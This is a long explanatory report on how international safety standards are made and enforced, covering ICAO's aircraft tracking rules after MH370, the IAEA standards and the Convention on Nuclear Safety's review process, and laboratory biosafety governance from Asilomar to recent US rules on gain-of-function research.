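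A position every 15 minutes still leaves a large area to search, because an airliner covers about 225 kilometres in that time. The reports also stop if the equipment fails or someone switches it off, and MH370's transponder stopped transmitting less than an hour after take-off. In March 2016 the Council therefore adopted a second standard, for aircraft in distress. According to ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, the aircraft must "autonomously" transmit, at least once a minute, information from which the airline can work out its position. That would narrow the gap between positions to about 15 kilometres.

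| | 15-minute tracking | Distress tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | November 2015 | March 2016 |
| First planned date for compliance | November 2016 | 1 January 2021 |
| Eventual date | 8 November 2018 | 1 January 2025 |
| Time since MH370 disappeared | 4 years 8 months | Almost 10 years 10 months |

Airlines could often meet the 15-minute standard with equipment they already had, but distress tracking needed new devices that regulators had to certify. In March 2020 the Council postponed the distress tracking deadline from 2021 to 2023. ICAO told Aviation Week (*ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*) that industry was not ready, so countries could not realistically have enforced the original deadline. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted certification and aircraft deliveries, and in July 2022 the Council postponed the deadline again. The standard now covers aircraft over 27 tonnes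 that receive their first certificate of airworthiness in 2024 or later, which had to have the system by 1 January 2025.

Some manufacturers missed even that date. ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024), a bulletin issued five days before the deadline, reported that certification was still late and that some countries were granting exemptions. ICAO left the date unchanged and reminded those countries to notify it of any differences from the standard. Because the standard applies only to new aircraft, an airliner as old as the missing Boeing 777 still does not need the system.

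### Criticisms of the procedure

Article 38 works only if states report their differences, and many do not. In a 2013 ICAO paper, *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, the Council called reporting "far from satisfactory". If a state has filed nothing, other governments cannot tell whether it complies or has never checked.

The Council's paper attributed states' failure to report differences more to lack of capacity than to bad faith. Most of the states that failed to report had no procedure for comparing their rules with ICAO's, and 52 per cent of audited states had no formal training programme for their staff. Some states struggled to translate the standards into their own languages. ICAO was also slow, in some cases taking an average of 22 months to publish the differences states had reported.

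In response, ICAO has moved reporting online, and by 2024 the system could show a government which standards it had not yet reported on, according to slides from ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). This should help a country that has the staff but loses track of its paperwork, though it helps less if the country has too few inspectors to know what its airlines actually do.

Even well-staffed regulators can be late in reporting where their rules differ from international standards. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) describes amendments on aeronautical charts and information that became applicable in November 2024. EU law was not ready in time, and member governments agreed to notify the resulting differences three weeks after that date.

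A second criticism is that standards take too long. Christopher Hart, then chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, called the response to MH370 "long overdue". ICAO argues that a deadline nobody can meet would only produce more exemptions, and the history of distress tracking supports this. The argument is weaker for the 15-minute standard, which needed less new equipment and which ICAO postponed at its advisory group's request before the Council had voted on it.

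National governments also slow the process down. Aviation Today's *Keeping Track of GADSS*, written when the distress standard was due to apply in 2023, reported that very few aviation authorities had put it into their own regulations. Many governments complain that ICAO changes its rules too often for them to keep up. The 2013 paper proposed that ICAO amend no annex more than once a calendar year and give states enough time to carry out each change. Faster revision would probably lead to more unreported differences, at least in countries that are already behind.

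Critics also object to how much the procedure depends on the industry it regulates. In the tracking case, an airline association's task force proposed the interval, and IATA's *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking* describes the association as "instrumental" in designing the wider system. ICAO also relies on manufacturers and airlines to tell it when new equipment will be ready, even though they pay for that equipment.

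The usual defence of industry's role is that airlines and manufacturers know things that regulators do not, and that governments make the decision. Article 50 bars a country's representative on the Council from having a financial interest in an international air service. Outside groups with other interests also take part, including the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA. These safeguards work better at the vote than during drafting. By the time a text reaches the Council, experts have settled most of the details, and governments may have little time to reopen them. The European Commission notes that ICAO sometimes issues the final documents only ten working days before the meeting, whereas the EU needs two to three months to agree its position. European representatives once had to ask the Council's president to postpone a vote, a request the Commission calls extremely rare.

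## Nuclear power safety under voluntary standards and a peer-review treaty

A nuclear power station needs a licence from only one government, so nuclear safety lacks the mutual recognition that pushes airlines and their governments towards ICAO's standards. It relies instead on the IAEA's voluntary standards, the general duties of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and reviews by other governments and plant operators.

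### Fundamentals, Requirements and Guides

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers. The top tier, the Safety Fundamentals, is a short document whose current version dates from 2006. Its objective is "to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionizing radiation", and it contains ten principles. The second tier, the Safety Requirements, sets out what governments, regulators and operators must do to meet that objective. It consists of seven general sets of requirements and seven specific ones, such as those for reactor design. The lowest and largest tier, the Safety Guides, recommends ways of meeting the Requirements.

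Backup power shows how the tiers fit together. One of the ten principles requires all practical efforts to prevent accidents and limit their effects. Under a Requirement on reactor design, a plant must therefore have an emergency power supply that still works when the grid connection fails. A Guide then describes how engineers can arrange the diesel generators, batteries and cables so that one fault does not disable them all. A regulator can accept a different arrangement if the operator shows that it is as safe.

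IAEA staff and experts from member states write the drafts. Five committees review them, one each for nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport safety, waste safety and emergency preparedness (IAEA's *Review committees* lists their members). A Commission on Safety Standards oversees the whole series. Governments can comment before the agency's Board of Governors establishes a new set of Requirements. The process takes several years and works by consensus. Many of the people involved work for the national regulators that will later use the standards.

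The IAEA has been cautious even in the projects it assists, where its standards are binding. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) recounts that a 1960 document allowed the agency to send safety inspectors to assisted plants in some circumstances, but it never sent any uninvited. When the agency revised the document in 1976, it replaced "inspections" with "safety missions". The new text still allowed the agency to start a mission itself, but two decades later it had not done so.

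Voluntary standards can still shape national rules. The British regulator, ONR, says in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that it used them as a benchmark when it reviewed the principles by which it judges nuclear plants. In 1992, Finland compared its regulations with a draft of the Fundamentals, principle by principle. Both countries have capable regulators, however, and a government with a weak one can ignore the standards.

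### Negotiating an "incentive" treaty

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. Governments agreed on treaties covering accident notification and emergency assistance within months, but a treaty on preventing accidents took another eight years. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed one at an IAEA conference in September 1991. Jankowitsch and Flakus report in *International convention on nuclear safety* that a group of legal and technical experts then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, with as many as 123 experts from 53 countries attending.

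Experts from mostly European countries with few or no nuclear plants wanted a detailed treaty that covered the whole nuclear industry, including waste and research reactors, and some wanted the IAEA to enforce it. Regulators from countries with large nuclear programmes preferred a single text of broad principles, limited to power plants. The IAEA's staff had suggested a general agreement to which states could add technical protocols over time, somewhat as ICAO adds annexes to the Chicago Convention. The countries with large programmes opposed this and largely prevailed. In exchange, they accepted a promise in the preamble to begin work on a separate treaty about radioactive waste.

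Delegates stated their disagreements at the final conference in Vienna in June 1994. The published proceedings, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), show that Austria would have preferred mandatory minimum technical standards and a regulatory role for the IAEA like its role in safeguards. The United States answered that detailed provisions would intrude on each government's responsibility for its own nuclear industry, and that the treaty was not meant to punish anyone. Brazil also opposed mandatory or punitive measures. India thought the treaty should cover military reactors as well. Switzerland's delegate preferred "an imperfect but acceptable convention" to none. The conference adopted the text without a vote on 17 June, and it came into force in October 1996.

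The negotiators called the treaty an "incentive" convention, meant to encourage states to improve rather than penalise them for falling short. It mainly targeted the older Soviet-designed reactors in central and eastern Europe. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995) explained to the Senate that countries could join early and apply general principles while still building up their regulators. A strict entry test would have excluded the countries whose reactors most worried their neighbours. The drafters therefore relied on governments wanting to look competent in front of their peers.

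### What the articles require

Articles 7 and 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1994) require every party to have a system for licensing and inspecting nuclear plants, with the power to suspend or revoke a licence. Each party must also have a regulator with enough authority, money and staff, and must keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. A ministry that both sells nuclear power to the public and decides whether a reactor is safe would violate this rule. The company that holds the licence keeps the main responsibility for safety.

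Article 17 covers siting. A state must have procedures for assessing anything about a location that could affect the plant's safety, and must reassess it as necessary over the plant's life. It must also consult neighbouring parties that an accident is likely to affect and give them enough information to make their own assessment, but they cannot veto the site.

Article 18 requires a plant's design to provide several layers of protection against a radioactive release, so that if one fails another still works. Engineers call this defence in depth. The technology must be proven by experience or supported by tests or analysis, and the design must account for how people will operate the plant.

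Article 6 covers plants that already existed when a state joined. The government must review their safety as soon as possible and urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements". If it cannot bring a plant up to the required level, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it may consider "the whole energy context" and the social and economic effects when deciding the timing. Turkey objected in 1994 that such a plant should close immediately whatever the cost. The softer wording let countries that depended on old reactors join without promising to close them by a particular date.

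Most of the treaty's articles require states to take "appropriate steps". It sets no maximum probability of an accident, and even for radiation doses it refers to each country's own limits. This makes it hard to show that a state is in breach. The duty to have an independent regulator is easier to check than most, because outsiders can at least see which ministry controls the regulator and who appoints its head.

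### The review cycle

The treaty's most specific duties concern reporting. Every three years, each party must submit a national report on how it has carried out its obligations and attend a meeting where the other parties review the report. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) gives figures for each stage of the cycle that ended in Vienna in April 2026.

National reports were due on 1 September 2025. Of the 98 parties, 11 submitted theirs late, including China, and 13 never submitted one. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant. The parties then had until 15 December to send one another written questions, and they sent 5,481. Thirty-three parties asked none. Most of them have no nuclear power plants, though Mexico does. The other 65 asked an average of 84 questions each, and Ukraine asked 276.

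Governments answered 5,246 questions by the deadline of 16 March 2026 and 156 after it, and left 79 unanswered. Only Lebanon, Tunisia and Bangladesh failed to respond to their questions. Lebanon and Tunisia have no nuclear plants, but Bangladesh is building its first and so has a great deal to gain from other countries' questions.

Eighty-seven parties attended the meeting, which ran from 13 to 24 April. They divided into seven country groups, each mixing countries with nuclear programmes of different sizes and countries with none. Over five days, 79 of the parties presented their reports to their groups and answered further questions. The other eight did not present. Each group heard about two presentations a day, so a country's whole nuclear safety system received less than half a day on average.

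Each group then agreed on its findings by consensus. The groups identified 22 "good practices", which other countries might copy, and 207 areas of good performance. They also recorded 57 suggestions and 164 "challenges", which are difficult problems or weaknesses that a country needs to work on. The President of the meeting asked countries to take account of several recurring issues, such as staff shortages and extreme weather, in their next reports. The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

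These totals are hard to compare between countries. The parties noted that groups had used different methods and reached different outcomes, despite checklists meant to prevent this. Because findings are agreed by consensus, the reviewed country also has a say in how its own are worded. A country may therefore have few challenges because it is safe or because its group was lenient.

The meeting also concluded that a "relatively high number" of parties had only partly met their duties in the review process, as in the two previous cycles. It asked the IAEA to continue its training before the next cycle. The countries that did not report have no reactors, so their absence hides no dangerous plants, but they lose a chance to ask about their neighbours' plants. The treaty has no penalty for failing to report.

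A greater weakness is that reviewers rely on what a government writes about itself. In the report it submitted in 2010, Japan said it had ensured implementation of the Convention. Hibbs (2015) judges in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that, in retrospect, Japan had not met the treaty's standards on regulatory independence and safe siting before the March 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. A reviewer with a written report and a few hours of discussion can notice that a regulator is part of the wrong ministry, but is much less likely to find that the regulator has accepted a poor analysis of flood risk.

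The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed the Convention's member countries, and most of those that replied saw the treaty as strengthening safety worldwide (*Nuclear Safety*, 2010). Only half of those surveyed replied (GAO, 2010), and they may be the governments that value the treaty most.

### The dispute over Zaporizhzhia

The treaty makes each state responsible for the nuclear plants "under its jurisdiction". Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. In its report for the 2026 meeting, Russia claimed that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction.

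Ukraine's supporters rejected the claim. The British government argued in *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (UK government, 2026) that under Article 4 only Ukraine may report on the plant. It asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting, saying that a report by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant undermines the whole review. Every EU member state except Hungary signed a joint statement, *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (EEAS, 2026), which lists ten articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from meeting. For example, Ukraine could not carry out the inspections required by Article 7 because its inspectors could not enter the site. *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (ENSREG and WENRA, 2026), issued by European regulators two weeks before the meeting, also condemned attacks on infrastructure essential to nuclear safety.

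The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked delegates to take geopolitical matters to other forums and keep the review technical. That was difficult because any discussion of the Zaporizhzhia plant's safety had to begin with deciding whose report to discuss. The meeting's summary records only that an unnamed party could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed over the reporting on Zaporizhzhia. Under Article 25, the parties must adopt the summary by consensus, so they needed wording that neither Russia nor Ukraine would block. The EU states welcomed even this brief mention.

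The Convention has no procedure for deciding which of two parties is responsible for a plant. Parties that disagree about its meaning must consult one another at a meeting, and it provides for no court or arbitrator. IAEA experts have been stationed at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 under arrangements separate from the Convention. The treaty does not mention armed conflict, although the Croatian delegate drew attention to the vulnerability of nuclear plants in wartime in 1994, after several years of war in Croatia.

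### The failed Swiss amendment

The most serious attempt to turn the Convention's general duties into specific ones followed the Fukushima accident. Russia and Switzerland first proposed making the IAEA's standards and peer reviews compulsory. Hibbs writes that China, India and the United States were among the countries that rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, adding a paragraph to Article 18.

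The Swiss text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required states to design and build plants with the objectives of preventing accidents and, if one happened, "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". This meant that even a melted core should not make the surrounding land uninhabitable for years. A second sentence said that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

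Few governments opposed the objective for new reactors, since manufacturers were already designing for it. Countries with older reactors, including the United States, objected to the sentence on existing plants. They argued that modern containment features would be prohibitively expensive to add, and in some cases impossible, so the plants would have to close. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were then at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

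The dispute was partly about how to make an old reactor safer. European regulators had for years required owners to keep upgrading their plants, and owners could afford it because electricity markets were heavily regulated. American plants sold power in more competitive markets, and their regulator had relied more on cheaper measures that changed less of the plant. Bloomberg cited some industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. American officials said their approach also worked. Russian and American officials argued that imposing European standards on everyone would be divisive, although Russia had favoured compulsory standards shortly after the accident.

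Reactor manufacturers also had interests at stake. Westinghouse's AP1000 is designed to hold a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and some Russian designs catch it in a structure underneath. Hibbs reports that each company urged its government to ensure the new rule would not favour a competitor's method.

Switzerland also faced a demanding amendment procedure. Under Article 32, the parties can adopt an amendment by consensus at a review meeting. Failing that, two-thirds of those present and voting can send it to a diplomatic conference, where it needs the votes of two-thirds of all parties. Three-quarters of the parties must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do. With 77 parties at the time, an amendment needed 52 votes at the conference and then 58 ratifications. Switzerland and the EU's 28 members together had 29 votes.

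The proposal passed its first vote in April 2014. Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, chaired a working group that met eight times to prepare for the conference. Its members thought the conference should decide by consensus, and the conference agreed when it opened on 9 February 2015. A single determined opponent could then block the amendment. Grossi told the delegates that consensus on the Swiss text was impossible and offered a declaration instead, which they adopted the same day.

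In the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, the parties compromised less on new plants than on old ones. The EU had put similar objectives into its own law in a July 2014 directive, seven months before the conference.

| | New plants | Existing plants | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss proposal, 2013 | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off the site | Apply the same objectives to find and make appropriate improvements | Binding on states that ratify |
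| EU directive, 2014 | Avoid early releases and large releases | Make reasonably practicable improvements towards the same objective | Binding on EU members |
| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | Avoid early releases, and those large enough to need long-term protective measures | Assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements | Political commitment only |

The declaration added little for existing plants, since Article 6 already required reasonably practicable improvements. It mainly added that countries should keep reassessing these plants against the new objective and describe the results in their national reports. France's regulator complained that the declaration did not strengthen any country's legal obligations. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved and that the resistance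 was mainly political. Grossi said it was "by and large" a good day for nuclear safety (IAEA, 2015).

### Whether binding targets would have driven states out

Opponents of the amendment argued that some countries with nuclear plants would leave or never join a treaty that set compulsory technical requirements, and that the other parties would then lose their only regular opportunity to question them. Grossi warned at the conference that a split into a "two tiered" regime would be a clear loss. Some evidence supported this view. Large nuclear states had already refused compulsory reviews in 2011, and a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material was still not in force ten years later because governments had been slow to ratify it.

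Supporters replied that a treaty every country can sign without changing anything does not make reactors safer. They saw Fukushima as a rare chance to show that the Convention could force improvements. They also believed that international benchmarks suited a treaty whose stated aim is a high level of safety worldwide.

The prediction that states would leave looks exaggerated, because the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. The United States could have declined to ratify and remained a party on the old terms. The two-tier regime that Grossi feared was the more likely result, and it would not obviously have been worse than the declaration. Countries outside the stricter tier would have had to explain at every review meeting why they had not joined it. But a bitter vote might have made them less willing to give the candid answers that the review depends on.

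The EU's experience only partly supports the Swiss side. Its members accepted binding objectives and stayed, but they already belonged to a union with courts that can enforce its law, and leaving it would have harmed them far more than leaving the Convention. They also limited the duty on old plants to what is reasonably practicable. The Swiss wording, which called for "appropriate" improvements, might have come to mean much the same. Hibbs notes that the parties would have had to decide what that wording specifically required after adopting it, which gave owners of old reactors a fair reason to worry.

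### Expert missions and the operators' own reviews

The treaty reviews are based on documents. A government that wants an outside opinion on a plant or regulator can invite a team of experts through the IAEA. One type, the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), examines how a plant is run. About a dozen specialists, many from plants in other countries, spend two to three weeks on site watching and interviewing staff and comparing what they find with the IAEA's standards. They leave recommendations, and a smaller team usually returns about a year and a half later to see what the plant has done about them. Pakistan told the 1994 conference that it had already hosted two such missions.

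The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which the IAEA has offered since 2006, does the same for regulators. The host first assesses itself against the standards. Senior regulators from other countries then check the assessment, accompany inspectors on their visits and report on gaps in the law, staffing or independence. These missions are the main way the voluntary standards are used to judge actual practice, but the governments that most need a mission may not request one. EU law partly addresses this problem by requiring each member state to invite an international review of its regulatory system at least every ten years.

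Plant operators also review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant is a member. Teams from other companies visit each station roughly every four years to examine areas such as maintenance, training and how managers respond to small faults. Companies have a strong reason to care about each other's performance. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the 1994 conference that an accident anywhere affects public confidence in nuclear power everywhere.

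The three kinds of review differ in how much outsiders can see. Governments can keep an OSART or IRRS report confidential, though many publish theirs. WANO gives its findings to the operator and does not publish them. Article 27 of the Convention keeps the debates at review meetings confidential, but the IAEA posts national reports online 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects. Only 12 of the 2026 reports were on the IAEA's website when the meeting took place, so people outside government had little chance to suggest questions.

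The case for secrecy is that people admit more when their admissions will not be published. A plant manager is more likely to show visiting reviewers a badly handled repair if the regulator will not fine the company for it and a competitor cannot use it in a sales pitch. Publishing some details, such as the layout of safety systems, could also help a saboteur. Washington describes the on-site reviews as collegial and nonconfrontational, and notes that the Convention's drafters tried to encourage the same spirit.

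Secrecy also makes the reviews hard to evaluate. If a WANO team finds the same fault at a plant twice, people living nearby may never learn of it, and a neighbouring government cannot raise it at a review meeting. Researchers cannot compare plants that followed the advice with plants that ignored it. The public cannot tell whether a plant received a favourable review because it is safe or because the reviewers were reluctant to criticise colleagues when their own plants would be reviewed next.

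## Biosafety through laboratory guidance and a treaty on modified organisms

An airline that carries a vial of Ebola virus must follow binding packing rules, which ICAO issues under one of its annexes. No treaty sets comparable safety standards for laboratories that handle pathogens. Scientists instead follow guidance from WHO and national agencies, usually because their country's law or the terms of their funding require it. The one binding safety treaty in the field, the Cartagena Protocol, covers trade in genetically modified organisms.

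### The pause on recombinant DNA

Funding became a means of enforcing laboratory safety in the 1970s, after molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and nobody knew whether it caused cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that a colleague, Bob Pollack, called Berg that June to ask why anyone would do this. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later.

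Other researchers soon had similar doubts. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, describes how participants at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or combining their DNA with that of animal viruses. Scientists appear to have observed the pause, although no government had ordered it.

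On 24 February 1975 some 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that sixteen journalists also attended. After four days the participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. These included physical safeguards, such as filtered cabinets and sealed rooms, and the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory as a biological safeguard.

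The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned this approach into detailed rules in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4. They also banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the committee that drafted the guidelines consisted mainly of professional biomedical researchers.

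NIH could enforce the Guidelines without a new law by making compliance a condition of its grants. A university that accepts the money must have a biosafety committee, including members from outside the university, to review its recombinant DNA work. All such work at the university must comply, including projects funded by others. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

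*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies complied voluntarily, although they had no grants to lose. Other countries adopted similar rules without a treaty. Britain set up an advisory group in 1976, with trade unionists and public representatives among its members, and in 1978 made it compulsory to notify the authorities of such work. West Germany also issued guidelines in 1978, based largely on the American ones. In 1990 the European Community adopted rules on contained work with modified microorganisms that were binding on its members. By then NIH had relaxed many of its original requirements because years of experiments had not produced the diseases that scientists had feared.

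### The dispute over Asilomar

The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall call the outcome "a remarkable success story". In their account, scientists faced an uncertain danger, stopped, agreed on precautions and loosened them as they learned more. Biologists could then use the technique to make products such as human insulin and new vaccines.

In a 2025 essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut criticises this use of Asilomar as a precedent and argues that the meeting's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. Critics mainly object that the organisers confined the agenda to laboratory hazards, and so decided which questions counted before anyone else could take part.

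The clearest omission was security. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and that they would not discuss that use. A working group on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, had asked for a treaty ban on building modified microorganisms for military purposes. According to Cobb, the organisers left this out of their draft conference statement because participants disagreed about whether any limit on research violated freedom of inquiry. They settled on a sentence that did not mention weapons, saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

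The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, already banned the development of new biological weapons, but Baltimore learned this only after the Asilomar conference, from an American arms control official. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly using recombinant DNA in a weapons programme that began before Asilomar. A statement by 150 scientists would probably not have stopped that programme, though a discussion might have alerted more biologists to the military uses of their work.

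Ethics and public participation were missing too. When Berg presented the SV40 plan to about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, they argued until midnight about whether scientists should do such things at all, though he would have preferred to talk about health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, which compares the West German and American debates, shows that many people outside the laboratory saw the technique as a step towards redesigning human beings. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent Asilomar an open letter demanding public participation, but none of its members attended. One member, Jonathan King, later said that sending a single left-wing delegate would have been "a set-up".

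A narrow agenda made agreement easier. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, opposed any declaration at all, and a longer list of subjects would have given them more allies. But the organisers had only postponed the public argument. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a dense city whose mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting the university. Vellucci held hearings and asked why the work could not be done in a more secure laboratory far from any town. The city council then suspended recombinant DNA research for three months and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to study it.

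In January 1977 the residents' board recommended letting the research continue under rules stricter than NIH's. Unlike the federal Guidelines, the city's rules also applied to companies. When a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink in June 1982, the company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer to city officials. The bacteria were not dangerous, but Biogen was seeking permission for a larger plant at the time.

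By 2024, some ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had the world's densest concentration of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the industry by making public opposition more predictable for investors. Harvard and MIT probably explain more of the growth, but the rules clearly did not drive companies away.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause risky work and agree on precautions. It is weaker evidence that self-regulation can control a serious hazard, because the hazard proved much smaller than the organisers feared. Berg was less certain about Asilomar than many of its later admirers. When asked in 1977 whether raising the alarm had been right, he said it was "in that time and place" but could not say what the answer would be a second time (Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute).

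### Four biosafety levels

The four grades of containment in the NIH Guidelines resemble the four biosafety levels that laboratories use today. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH set out the biosafety levels in 1984 in a manual for microbiological laboratories, including those that do not modify genes. The manual is advisory, but American funders often require laboratories to follow it. Many other countries use the same four levels.

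| Level | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baker's yeast | Ordinary bench, hand washing, no food or drink |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or create fine droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinets for all open work; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves; filtered exhaust; decontamination of all waste |

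Each level adds barriers to those below it. *Salmonella* mostly infects people who swallow it, so gloves and careful technique prevent most infections. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so a level 3 laboratory keeps its air pressure lower than the corridor's, which makes air flow in when someone opens a door. At level 4, staff who wear suits go through a chemical shower before taking them off.

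The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. American guidance allows a hospital laboratory to test blood samples containing HIV at level 2, but recommends level 3 for producing the virus in industrial quantities. For this reason biologists distinguish an organism's "risk group", which ranks how dangerous it is, from the biosafety level of the laboratory, but people often assume that an organism in risk group 3 always needs a level 3 laboratory.

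### WHO's move to risk assessment

WHO tried to correct that assumption in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in December 2020. Earlier editions organised their advice around risk groups and the four levels. The new edition recommends that each laboratory assess its own work in five steps. Staff gather information about the organism and the procedure, then estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. They decide what level of risk is acceptable, choose and install safeguards, and review the result regularly.

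Every laboratory must meet a set of "core requirements", which WHO considers enough for most diagnostic work. If the assessment shows a higher risk, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" that address it. The most dangerous work needs "maximum containment measures", which are close to the old level 4.

For COVID-19, WHO recommended containment equivalent to biosafety level 3 for growing the virus, which produces large amounts of infectious material. A laboratory that only tested swabs for the virus's genetic material could work at the equivalent of level 2. If every country had required level 3 for any work with the virus, many district hospitals could not have tested for it.

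Cost was one reason for moving away from fixed biosafety levels. A level 3 laboratory is expensive and needs constant power and skilled engineers. If its ventilation fails, it may be less safe than a simple room where people work carefully. Fixed levels also drew attention to buildings, although many laboratory infections result from poor technique or training.

The new approach requires more judgement from the people who run laboratories. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has two sets of doors, but needs much more expertise to judge whether it has correctly estimated the chance of a spill. A director who wants to save money can also underestimate the risk. Fixed levels work better where inspectors have little training, while risk assessment suits experienced staff who handle unusual organisms. Most countries have kept the four levels in their own rules.

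The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 35001 in 2019 as a voluntary management standard for any organisation that handles hazardous biological material. It covers both accidents and theft, and requires senior managers to assign responsibility for risk, train staff, investigate incidents and audit the results. It does not specify what kind of room each organism needs. A laboratory can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, which may help it win customers or grants, but certification mainly shows that the laboratory has a working system for managing risk.

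### Laboratories that the rules miss

How much of this guidance is compulsory depends on national law. Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, regardless of who funds it. EU law obliges employers to protect workers from biological agents and regulates the contained use of modified microorganisms. The United States has binding rules for everyone who holds listed "select agents", such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. For unlisted pathogens, much of American biosafety depends on grant conditions.

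In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory whose owner sold medical test kits. Officials found about a thousand mice and thousands of vials, some labeled with names such as HIV and malaria. The laboratory received no federal research grants, so it did not have to register a biosafety committee with NIH.

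Maximum-containment (biosafety level 4) laboratories raise the same problem on a larger scale. The Global BioLabs project counted about fifty in operation in 2023 and nearly twenty more that governments were building or planning. A country can open one without an international licence or proof that its regulator is competent to oversee it. WHO inspects the two laboratories that hold smallpox virus, but has no general right to inspect the others. In 2001, governments gave up on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. A country with a weak regulator can therefore build a level 4 laboratory with foreign help and run it with little outside scrutiny.

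In May 2024 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk. According to a summary by the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, the resolution asks governments to include laboratory risks in their national plans, train staff, and promote a risk-based approach to accidental and deliberate releases. It also asks WHO's secretariat to provide technical help, monitor developments and convene discussions on developing standards. The resolution gives governments a reason to act and WHO a mandate to help, but it is not binding and provides for no inspectors.

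### American rules on dangerous research since 2025

Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. Scientists use them to study how a virus might evolve or whether a vaccine would still work. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), warned that unrestricted research of this kind could cause widespread deaths. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order also ended federal funding for such work in countries such as China and Iran, and in others whose oversight the government considers inadequate.

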